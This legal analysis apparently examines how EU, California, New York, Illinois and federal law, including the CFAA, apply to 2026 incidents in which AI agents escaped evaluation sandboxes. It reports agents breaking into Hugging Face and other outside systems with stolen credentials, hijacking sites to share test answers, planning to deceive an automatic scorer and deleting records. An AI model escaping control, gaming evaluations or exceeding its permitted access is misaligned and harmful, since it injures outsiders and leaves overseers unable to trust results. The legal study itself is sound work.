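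This deals with systems, but the duties that matter most here apply to models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs access to files, code and other tools to be of much use for everyday work, so most models in serious internal use would be part of a system. Pistillo therefore expects few internally deployed models to fall outside these duties, and Kwon and Casper reach much the same conclusion.

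A developer could object to relying on Recital 97, because recitals explain a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 2 mentions only placing models on the market. Pistillo uses the same principle about recitals to reject a reading of Recital 109 that would exempt more research. The likely reply is that Recital 97 explains what placing on the market means without contradicting Article 2. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a recital may help interpret a rule.

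The literal wording of Article 2 supports the developer, but the regulator can point out that, under that reading, the Act would cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the model duties when it is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. Summarising meetings would qualify, but writing the code of a commercial product probably wouldn't. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

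The argument from own use brings models that staff rely on for work under the Act, but it brings in a test only when the model was already in service. An agent in a cyber evaluation is also a model built into a system with tools, and the company is using it, but nobody can test an agent without running it. If every run counted as own use, the testing exclusion would cover almost nothing, and a court is unlikely to read one provision in a way that leaves another with almost no effect.

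### The duties on the most capable models

Among the models it covers, the Act places the strictest duties on those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act therefore requires these developers to run the same general kind of test that went wrong in 2026.

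A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories agree to assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model is placed on the market, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. As Kwon and Casper point out, each company sets its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. A company could decide that a sandbox is a low-risk setting and apply lighter precautions there.

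The Code's incident reporting also covers a model's whole lifecycle and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Kwon and Casper take this to mean that the authorities would hear of a breach even if the company never released the model. This is only partly convincing because, as they also note, the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Once a model is covered, its provider's obligations extend to its whole lifecycle, including earlier tests. But a prototype that the company neither releases nor puts to use may never be covered, and the Code's reporting rules would then not apply to it.

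Suppose two companies each have a serious breach during testing. One fixes the problem and releases its model in Europe, so it must account for the breach as part of the model's development. The other abandons its model and may not have to tell the authorities anything. Abandoning a dangerous model is often the right decision, but the authorities would learn less from the company with the worse result.

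The Code's most informative documents, its Model Reports, come even later. They contain detailed evaluation results and describe a model's capabilities. A signatory must provide one when it places a model on the market, and update it if the capabilities change materially, for example because the model has gained new tools. The authorities therefore have no such report while the developer is testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off, though the timing makes sense if the report is meant to justify release. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, the authorities mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

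### Three cases

A model already on sale in Europe is the easiest case for a regulator. Assuming OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the Hugging Face breach, on the EU market before the breach, the testing exclusion had ended for that model. OpenAI could argue that the version without production safeguards was a different system, which it had never supplied to anyone. That might work for the duties on systems, but Article 55 applies to the model, and removing filters and a system prompt does not change the model. The argument would be stronger for a "helpful-only" version, because extra training would have altered the model.

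Most of the agents in that breach ran instead on the research prototype, an unreleased model in a sandbox. The testing exclusion most likely covers them, because the escape was not real-world testing as the Act defines it and an evaluation is not own use. It is doubtful that the scientific exemption applies, but it isn't needed if the testing exclusion does. The Act therefore probably applied differently to agents depending on which model they ran on, even though they shared a message board and attacked the same company. In practice, OpenAI may have had to report the whole incident because Sol was involved, since it would be hard to describe one model's part without the other's.

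An unreleased model that employees use for daily work is an intermediate case. If some of those employees are in the EU, the company has arguably put a system into service for its own use, and Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. The exemption for scientific research would not help, because the staff use the model for ordinary work as well. The company's best defence is the exception for purely internal processes, but this is harder to rely on if an agent with internet access harms an outsider, because the agent may well have affected somebody's rights. If the company gives the model only to staff in California, the argument that the Act applies is much weaker, though it might become stronger if they share the model's output with colleagues in Europe.

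### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, but that doesn't affect a prototype that its developer doesn't intend to sell.

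These powers began shortly after the Hugging Face breach, and Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* presented the breach as an early test of whether regulators can keep up. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for conduct in July, when the duties applied but the power to punish violations did not. The timing is clearer for Anthropic's fourth case, a January break-in that the company discovered only in August, because any failure to report it promptly would have come after the powers began. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal case over any of the 2026 incidents or issued guidance on agents that escape from tests.

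The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act on July 27 but did not change the exclusions for testing and scientific research, the definitions of own use and real-world testing, or the duties in Article 55. Legislators had settled the text before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the fact that it doesn't address escaped agents doesn't mean they decided not to regulate such tests.

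The Omnibus widened the rules on planned real-world tests. Article 60 of the EU AI Act now also covers high-risk systems in several kinds of regulated product. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow tests of AI in certain other products, including machinery, under their own national frameworks. Both changes concern high-risk systems, so they do not cover a general-purpose model in a hacking exercise.

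In a more relevant change, the European Union made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including when the company itself uses them. This fits the view that a developer can be the user of its own system under the Act, though the rule might refer only to companies that use their own released products. For these systems, the Office can order access and explanations, require a company to preserve its data, and question staff during inspections. Preserving data could be useful after a test goes wrong, since the transcripts are often the only full record.

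The AI Office may not be able to use all these powers. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit responsible for enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The new inspection powers also cover only premises in the Union. For a test run in California, the Office would have to rely on requests for documents and access, and a developer could respond that the Act never covered the test.

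## What United States AI laws require of internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's law on frontier AI applies most directly to their tests. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. No other state had such a law in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But California said the breach did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

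California was probably right, but for a different reason than in Europe. SB 53 has no general exemption for models in testing, but its definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that agents could escape and attack other companies for days without meeting it.

### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above that. The definitions don't depend on release, so an unreleased prototype can be a frontier model. Whether OpenAI's research prototype was one depends on how much computing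 its training used, and the state would have to get that figure from OpenAI.

The main duty that depends on deployment is to publish a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments. To "deploy" means to "make a frontier model available to a third party", whether to run it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Anthropic therefore doesn't deploy a model when it gives one to Irregular for testing, and a test on the developer's own machines involves no third party.

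Most of the other duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

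- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes development, so a test can create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. An escaped hacking agent fits two of the three descriptions.

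### Duties that apply inside the company

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

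The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses it, how deeply it builds the model into its work or how far it relies on the output. OpenAI's July experiments, with tens of thousands of agents, were extensive in volume. But a developer gets much of its evidence about risk from evaluations, and it can't review an evaluation's results before running it. A court would therefore probably read the provision as covering use for work rather than evaluations. That argument is weaker for the restart on July 7, when OpenAI already had results from earlier runs and a list of things that had gone wrong.

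The duty to follow the framework may cover more of a developer's testing than the review does. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor its sandboxes and then doesn't, it violates SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. However, developers write their own frameworks, and because they can be fined for breaking their promises, they have a reason to say little about their tests. OpenAI's framework applies its risk assessments to internally deployed models only "in some cases".

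In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns released models, and California's attorney general would have to prove it in court to obtain a penalty.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where companies submit them confidentially. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives the company's own characterisation, not the evaluation data behind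 it. The public receives neither, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law. An outsider can't find out whether OpenAI mentioned its agents' behaviour in April, May and June.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are covered. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue on June 27 might qualify, since answering alerts is a way of addressing risk. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while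 doing other work probably wouldn't, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

Penalties under SB 53 cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Hugging Face could not use the statute to recover its costs, but the statute does not affect its rights under other laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic check on compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

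### The breach and the harm thresholds

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply whether or not the model has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The deadlines cover the Hugging Face breach only if it fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute.

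The clause on model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) covers theft, tampering or unauthorised access "that results in death or bodily injury". It doesn't apply here because OpenAI's agents took source code, credentials and private data, and neither company has reported any injury.

Loss of control of a frontier model is also a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt. The 50-person threshold doesn't apply to this clause, so one injury would be enough. If an escaped agent disabled a hospital's systems and a patient was injured as a result, the developer would have to report it.

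The thresholds for casualties and damage do matter for "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The breach was the kind of event this category covers, a cyberattack by unsupervised agents that had evaded their developer's control. But it killed and injured no one, and it almost certainly caused less than $1 billion in damage. Stolen code and data can count towards that total, because SB 53 includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares cannot. Hugging Face hasn't published its losses, but even if its request for $100 million of computing power reflected the full cost, that would be a tenth of the threshold.

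The attorney general could argue that "harm" in this clause has no minimum, so that a smaller loss counts once a catastrophic risk has begun to materialise. This reading is strained, because the risk in question is of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and it materialises when one of those happens.

### The clause on deception

The remaining clause requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" meant to restrain it, and is the best basis for arguing that OpenAI had to report the breach.

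METR's view that many agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer is some evidence of deception. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so it looks like a form of monitoring. They had also got past OpenAI's controls on internet access, but they did so by exploiting software flaws, which isn't obviously deception. They also often discussed their actions in written reasoning that OpenAI could read. The deceptive part of the plan may never have got beyond preparation.

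The statute excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". All this happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym tests hacking ability, and nobody designed it to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The exclusion would fit a red-team exercise in which researchers try to get a model to switch off its own monitoring. Without the exclusion, a safety team would have to report its experiment to the state whenever it succeeded in eliciting deception. But if a model escaped from such an exercise, the exclusion could remove the duty to report when a report would matter.

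The hardest requirement is that the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no baseline for the increase. A regulator could point out that about 700 agents cooperated in an attack, that they had administrator-level access to a platform many developers depend on, and that METR thought the damage could have been greater. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted test answers and that the one change they made to Hugging Face's code never reached the live product. Both positions are reasonable, but a court seems more likely to reach the state's conclusion, mainly because so many separate requirements have to be met at once.

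If OpenAI had been required to report the incident, its report could have contained far less than the technical report it published voluntarily in late August. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role on July 20, so the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

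### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic's four cases are further from the definition. They caused no known injuries, and the losses Anthropic describes are far below $1 billion. The agents did not need to deceive Anthropic to get out, because an internet connection was already open. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded misled users of the public registry, and the false tip misled the Philadelphia police, but neither misled Anthropic.

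Two earlier OpenAI cases are closer. In May, the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site and RubyGems, a platform for sharing code, to pass test answers to one another. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found it, and probably had no legal duty to, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Agents that share answers make their developer's test results less reliable, and a false score on a test of dangerous abilities could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. It is again debatable whether that amounts to "materially increased catastrophic risk".

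Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told the magazine that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify under the state laws. This is a problem even by SB 53's own standards, because the law is supposed to give policymakers evidence about AI risks before they legislate further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that have become real since the law passed. It concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

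The narrow definition was a political choice. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to Newsroom America, it would have required broader incident reporting, annual audits and a kill switch. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed the original. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

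SB 53 requires an annual review, but the review may not address this problem. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's definitions, including all four kinds of critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on July 6, the day before OpenAI restarted its evaluations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies independent audits as the main way the Illinois law goes further than the other two.

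None of the three laws appears to have changed since the incidents became public. The table compares them as they stand in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
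| When the deadline starts to run | On discovering the incident | On determining that one occurred, or on learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
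| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

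The difference in deadlines could matter when a company has warnings that it doesn't fully understand. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board by early July. In California, a company in that position can argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the deadline starts to run once the developer knows facts from which a reasonable person would conclude that an incident had occurred. If the agents' behaviour before the breach had met the deception clause, and OpenAI had known enough on June 27 to start both deadlines, California's 15 days would have ended on July 12, in the middle of the attack, and New York's 72 hours on June 30, a week before the restart.

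New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A commercial model with customers in New York is covered, but a prototype kept inside a Californian laboratory may not be. A regulator could argue that an agent operates in New York when it runs commands on a server there, though the statute doesn't define "operating". The law also lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or "factor" caused the harm, whereas California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomous action.

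New York has one advantage over the other two states because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include information about what happens after a critical safety incident. The office might use this power to ask about lesser incidents during tests, though a developer would probably object that an agency can't use a rule to avoid a threshold that legislators chose.

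Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an auditor with no financial interest in the developer to check each year whether the developer has complied with its framework and related duties. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials and must assess the developer's internal controls. This could give an outsider access to test records under a state law for the first time. But the duties largely depend on the developer's own framework, so the auditor will have little to check about sandboxes if the developer commits to little about them there.

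Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. If so, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would most likely go unreported under that standard.

### Federal rules and the focus on release

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. All three states would let a developer satisfy their reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, but that option is of little use until one exists. Meanwhile, public authorities have relied on older laws, and California has sued OpenAI.

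A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The framework is hard to assess in detail because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

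Even this informal pressure concerned who could use the models. A limit on the release of GPT-5.6 doesn't restrict how OpenAI tests it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the 30-day period before release would never have begun for that model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate on the day Newsom signed SB 53, has a similar weakness. The bill, which has not become law, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers including scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper think this duty would arguably cover a system that a company built only for its own research. But the bill bans developers from deploying a system without complying, and it defines deployment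 as releasing the system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

An agent that breaks out of a sandbox hasn't left its developer's custody in this sense. In July the models stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands to other people's computers, and OpenAI had released nothing, so the ban would not have applied. On the duty to take part, Kwon and Casper point out that officials can only request materials from a developer they know about. A company could ignore the programme for years while using a powerful system internally, and nobody would find out unless an employee talked or the company released the system.

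A legal duty that begins when a model is released misses internal tests, partly because a test can harm someone months before the release, which may never happen. The documents that a developer prepares for release also describe the model with its filters and standing instructions in place. The agents in a cyber evaluation may have neither, so a regulator could approve everything about the released product without learning anything about the sandbox used for the test.

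Legislators have a practical reason to keep tying requirements to a model's release. Unlike a test, a release is a public event with a date, so a regulator can see whether a company filed its papers on time. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must still cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop" a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statutes require the statement to contain only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but they allow the agencies to ask for more.

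## Hacking laws and the question of whose act it was

Hacking statutes apply whether or not a company has released a model, and none requires a billion dollars in damage. If an OpenAI employee had taken credentials and data from Hugging Face over the weekend of July 11, prosecutors would have had a fairly routine case. But the main offences cover people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target.

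An AI agent has no legal personality, so a victim can't sue it and a prosecutor can't charge it. A court must instead decide whether to attribute the agent's act or state of mind to the company, which means treating it as the company's own. It could attribute the act without the state of mind. For example, it might hold that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers through its agents, but not that OpenAI knew what the agents had written in their reasoning.

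### Ways of attributing an agent's act

The simplest way to decide whose act it was is to treat the agent as the company's tool. In 2006 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, considered a computer program an instrument of the person using it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result when it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators.

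But if a court treats the agents as tools, they have no knowledge to attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI would have known only what its staff knew, and the agents' reasoning would be just a record of how the tools behaved. That may be enough for a negligence claim, but most hacking offences require knowledge.

The alternative is to compare the agent to an employee. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites an article by Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. OpenAI's agents would probably qualify, because OpenAI chose their tasks, ran them on its own computers and wanted the results.

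Herbosch argues that AI agents largely fit the existing law on harm caused by products, with some refinements. This is closer to the tool approach, and it avoids a difficulty with the employee comparison. An employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and an agent without legal personality can't commit one, so a court would have to ask what the agent's liability would have been if it were a person.

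Employers are usually not liable for acts outside the assigned task, such as a delivery driver robbing a bank on the way. But an employee who breaks the rules is not necessarily acting outside the job. If the driver speeds against company policy while making deliveries and crashes, the employer usually pays. California's courts also ask whether the act was a typical risk of the business. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified weakness, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. Even so, hacking one target when told to hack another seems more like speeding on a delivery than robbing a bank.

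METR's finding that many agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer complicates this comparison. An employee who burgles another company to cheat on the employer's exam is hardly working for the employer. The finding also affects whether the law would attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its human agents learn in their work, except when they act against the company for their own ends. OpenAI could rely on that exception, but a claimant could reply that the AI agents had no ends of their own and pursued a high score because OpenAI had trained them to.

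A contracted evaluator is another possible defendant. In Anthropic's cases, Irregular built the test environments and Anthropic supplied the model. A company is often not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor it hires, but there are exceptions when the company keeps control of the work or the work is unusually dangerous. This rule wouldn't protect Anthropic from a claim about its own part in the test. Irregular might also count as a user of the agent, depending on who started and supervised the runs.

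A court could therefore attribute the same intrusion to both companies. But Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection, so they still might not have violated a hacking statute. Their contract may settle which of them bears the cost, but it can't take away a victim's claim against either.

### The defence that California removed

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not avoid attribution by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Legislators passed the section as Assembly Bill 316, and it has been in effect since January 2026. The wording probably covers a contracted evaluator as well as the developer.

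California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence changes less than it might seem. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. Hancock (2026), in *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, points out that the law doesn't create strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. A plaintiff still has to prove that the AI caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct.

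Defendants may also present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI could point to the unknown flaw in JFrog's software, or to the Hugging Face users who had left credentials in public. Two business groups that opposed the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared it would bar any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

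The section is less clear about claims that depend on knowledge. Suppose a plaintiff alleges that OpenAI knowingly entered a computer, and OpenAI answers that its agents did this without any employee knowing. OpenAI would say it is denying something the plaintiff must prove rather than raising a defence. The plaintiff could reply that OpenAI "may not assert" the agents' autonomy for any purpose, and that the section expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault but doesn't mention knowledge or intent.

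OpenAI seems to have the better argument. The Senate's briefing discusses negligence and doesn't suggest that legislators wanted to remove the mental element from other laws. Removing it could make a company liable for "knowingly" doing something that no person there knew about, and legislators probably wouldn't make such a large change by leaving a word out of a list.

The section also applies only to civil suits in which the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it doesn't help a prosecutor. And a state rule about defences wouldn't normally control a claim under a federal statute.

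### What the federal statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law. The text on govinfo, the government's document website, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically everything on the internet. The agents used stolen credentials to take private data from Hugging Face, which clearly fits this part of the offence.

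The law is less clear about the takeover of the test application that a Modal customer ran without requiring a login. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access without authorization, but taking over an application goes well beyond reading a page.

Other CFAA offences cover damage, which means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records would count as damage, but copying source code might not. One of these offences requires the defendant to cause damage intentionally. For two others, the access must be intentional, but the defendant can cause the damage recklessly or even without fault.

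This makes it harder to use the statute against careless testing. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). But recklessness about whether an agent will get into an outsider's computer isn't enough for any of these CFAA offences.

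In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a "worm", a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than Morris expected and crashed machines across the early internet. An appeals court upheld Morris's CFAA conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove intentional access but not intentional damage. The worm's break-ins counted as Morris's, which supports the tool approach. But Morris had designed the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had set its agents to attack targets inside a sandbox.

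### Whether an agent's intent can make a company guilty

At a Senate hearing around the end of September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm discussed the reports on the Hugging Face breach. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", they would read like an indictment with "the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

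Ohm's comparison of the agents to an employee is a good answer to the claim that their conduct was too strange for existing law. The agents used stolen passwords, took data and noted in writing that they were not supposed to. But in Ohm's version the employee makes that admission, and under federal law a company is criminally liable for an employee's offence only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A false score on OpenAI's own test doesn't benefit OpenAI. Prosecutors could say that the agents were trying to complete a task the company wanted done, but the instructions and the plan to deceive the scorer would weaken that argument. Even if a court accepted the comparison, it might acquit the company.

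Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that a CFAA charge would be the wrong approach under the present statute. One reason is that the department's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that covers the CFAA, requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Kiran Raj, another former senior official, similarly told Tucker that an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

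The manual suggests several ways to prove knowledge, including the defendant's own statements. The agents' reasoning would be excellent evidence of this kind if it counted as OpenAI's own statements. Otherwise, prosecutors would need to show that an employee knew what the agents were doing, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone who knew while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

On the public evidence, Bailey is right about a criminal charge over the July breach. But most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, and it does not show what the people who approved the restart had been told. An internal message showing that someone watched agents use an outsider's credentials and let them continue would change the case, because prosecutors could rely on that person's knowledge.

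The authorities have shown little interest in testing the theory. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested in September that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which none of the companies appears to have done. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised more broadly to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. When Tucker reported these remarks on September 24, the FBI had not announced any investigation into the hacks.

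Bailey also doubted that changing the CFAA would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Neutrality is a reason not to create an offence only for AI, but legislators could still extend the statute to reckless access by any kind of software.

### Whether repetition supplies knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked an outsider could say it didn't know this was possible. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, another one would be "at a minimum knowing".

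The argument depends on when companies learned of the incidents, which could be months after they happened. Anthropic's four cases all took place before it stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, and it says it was unaware of them at the time. A company doesn't gain knowledge from a break-in that nobody has noticed, so the argument is weak against Anthropic for those cases, even though there were four.

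OpenAI was in a weaker position when it restarted its evaluations on July 7. Its staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May and had gained administrator rights over the package service in June. It is less clear what they knew about attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked the RubyGems platform in May, so it could matter a lot when employees learned of it. Since OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, no frontier developer can plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem.

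Knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it is happening. A car company can be sure that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, but the law doesn't treat it as knowingly killing anyone. The CFAA requires intentional access to a computer, and awareness of a general danger is closer to recklessness.

Kajunju's argument gets stronger as the odds rise, because criminal law often treats a person as knowing a result that is practically certain. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took severely harmful actions in most runs of Anthropic's simulated copy of its case. A company that ran that model hundreds of times with an internet connection it knew about could hardly be surprised by an intrusion. It would probably answer that it expected the sandbox to hold. Every known escape makes that answer less believable, so repetition may matter most as evidence against a company's claim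 that it trusted its own barriers.

Earlier incidents also matter outside the hacking statutes, because a claimant who can't prove knowledge may still use them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

### A victim's claim under the federal statute

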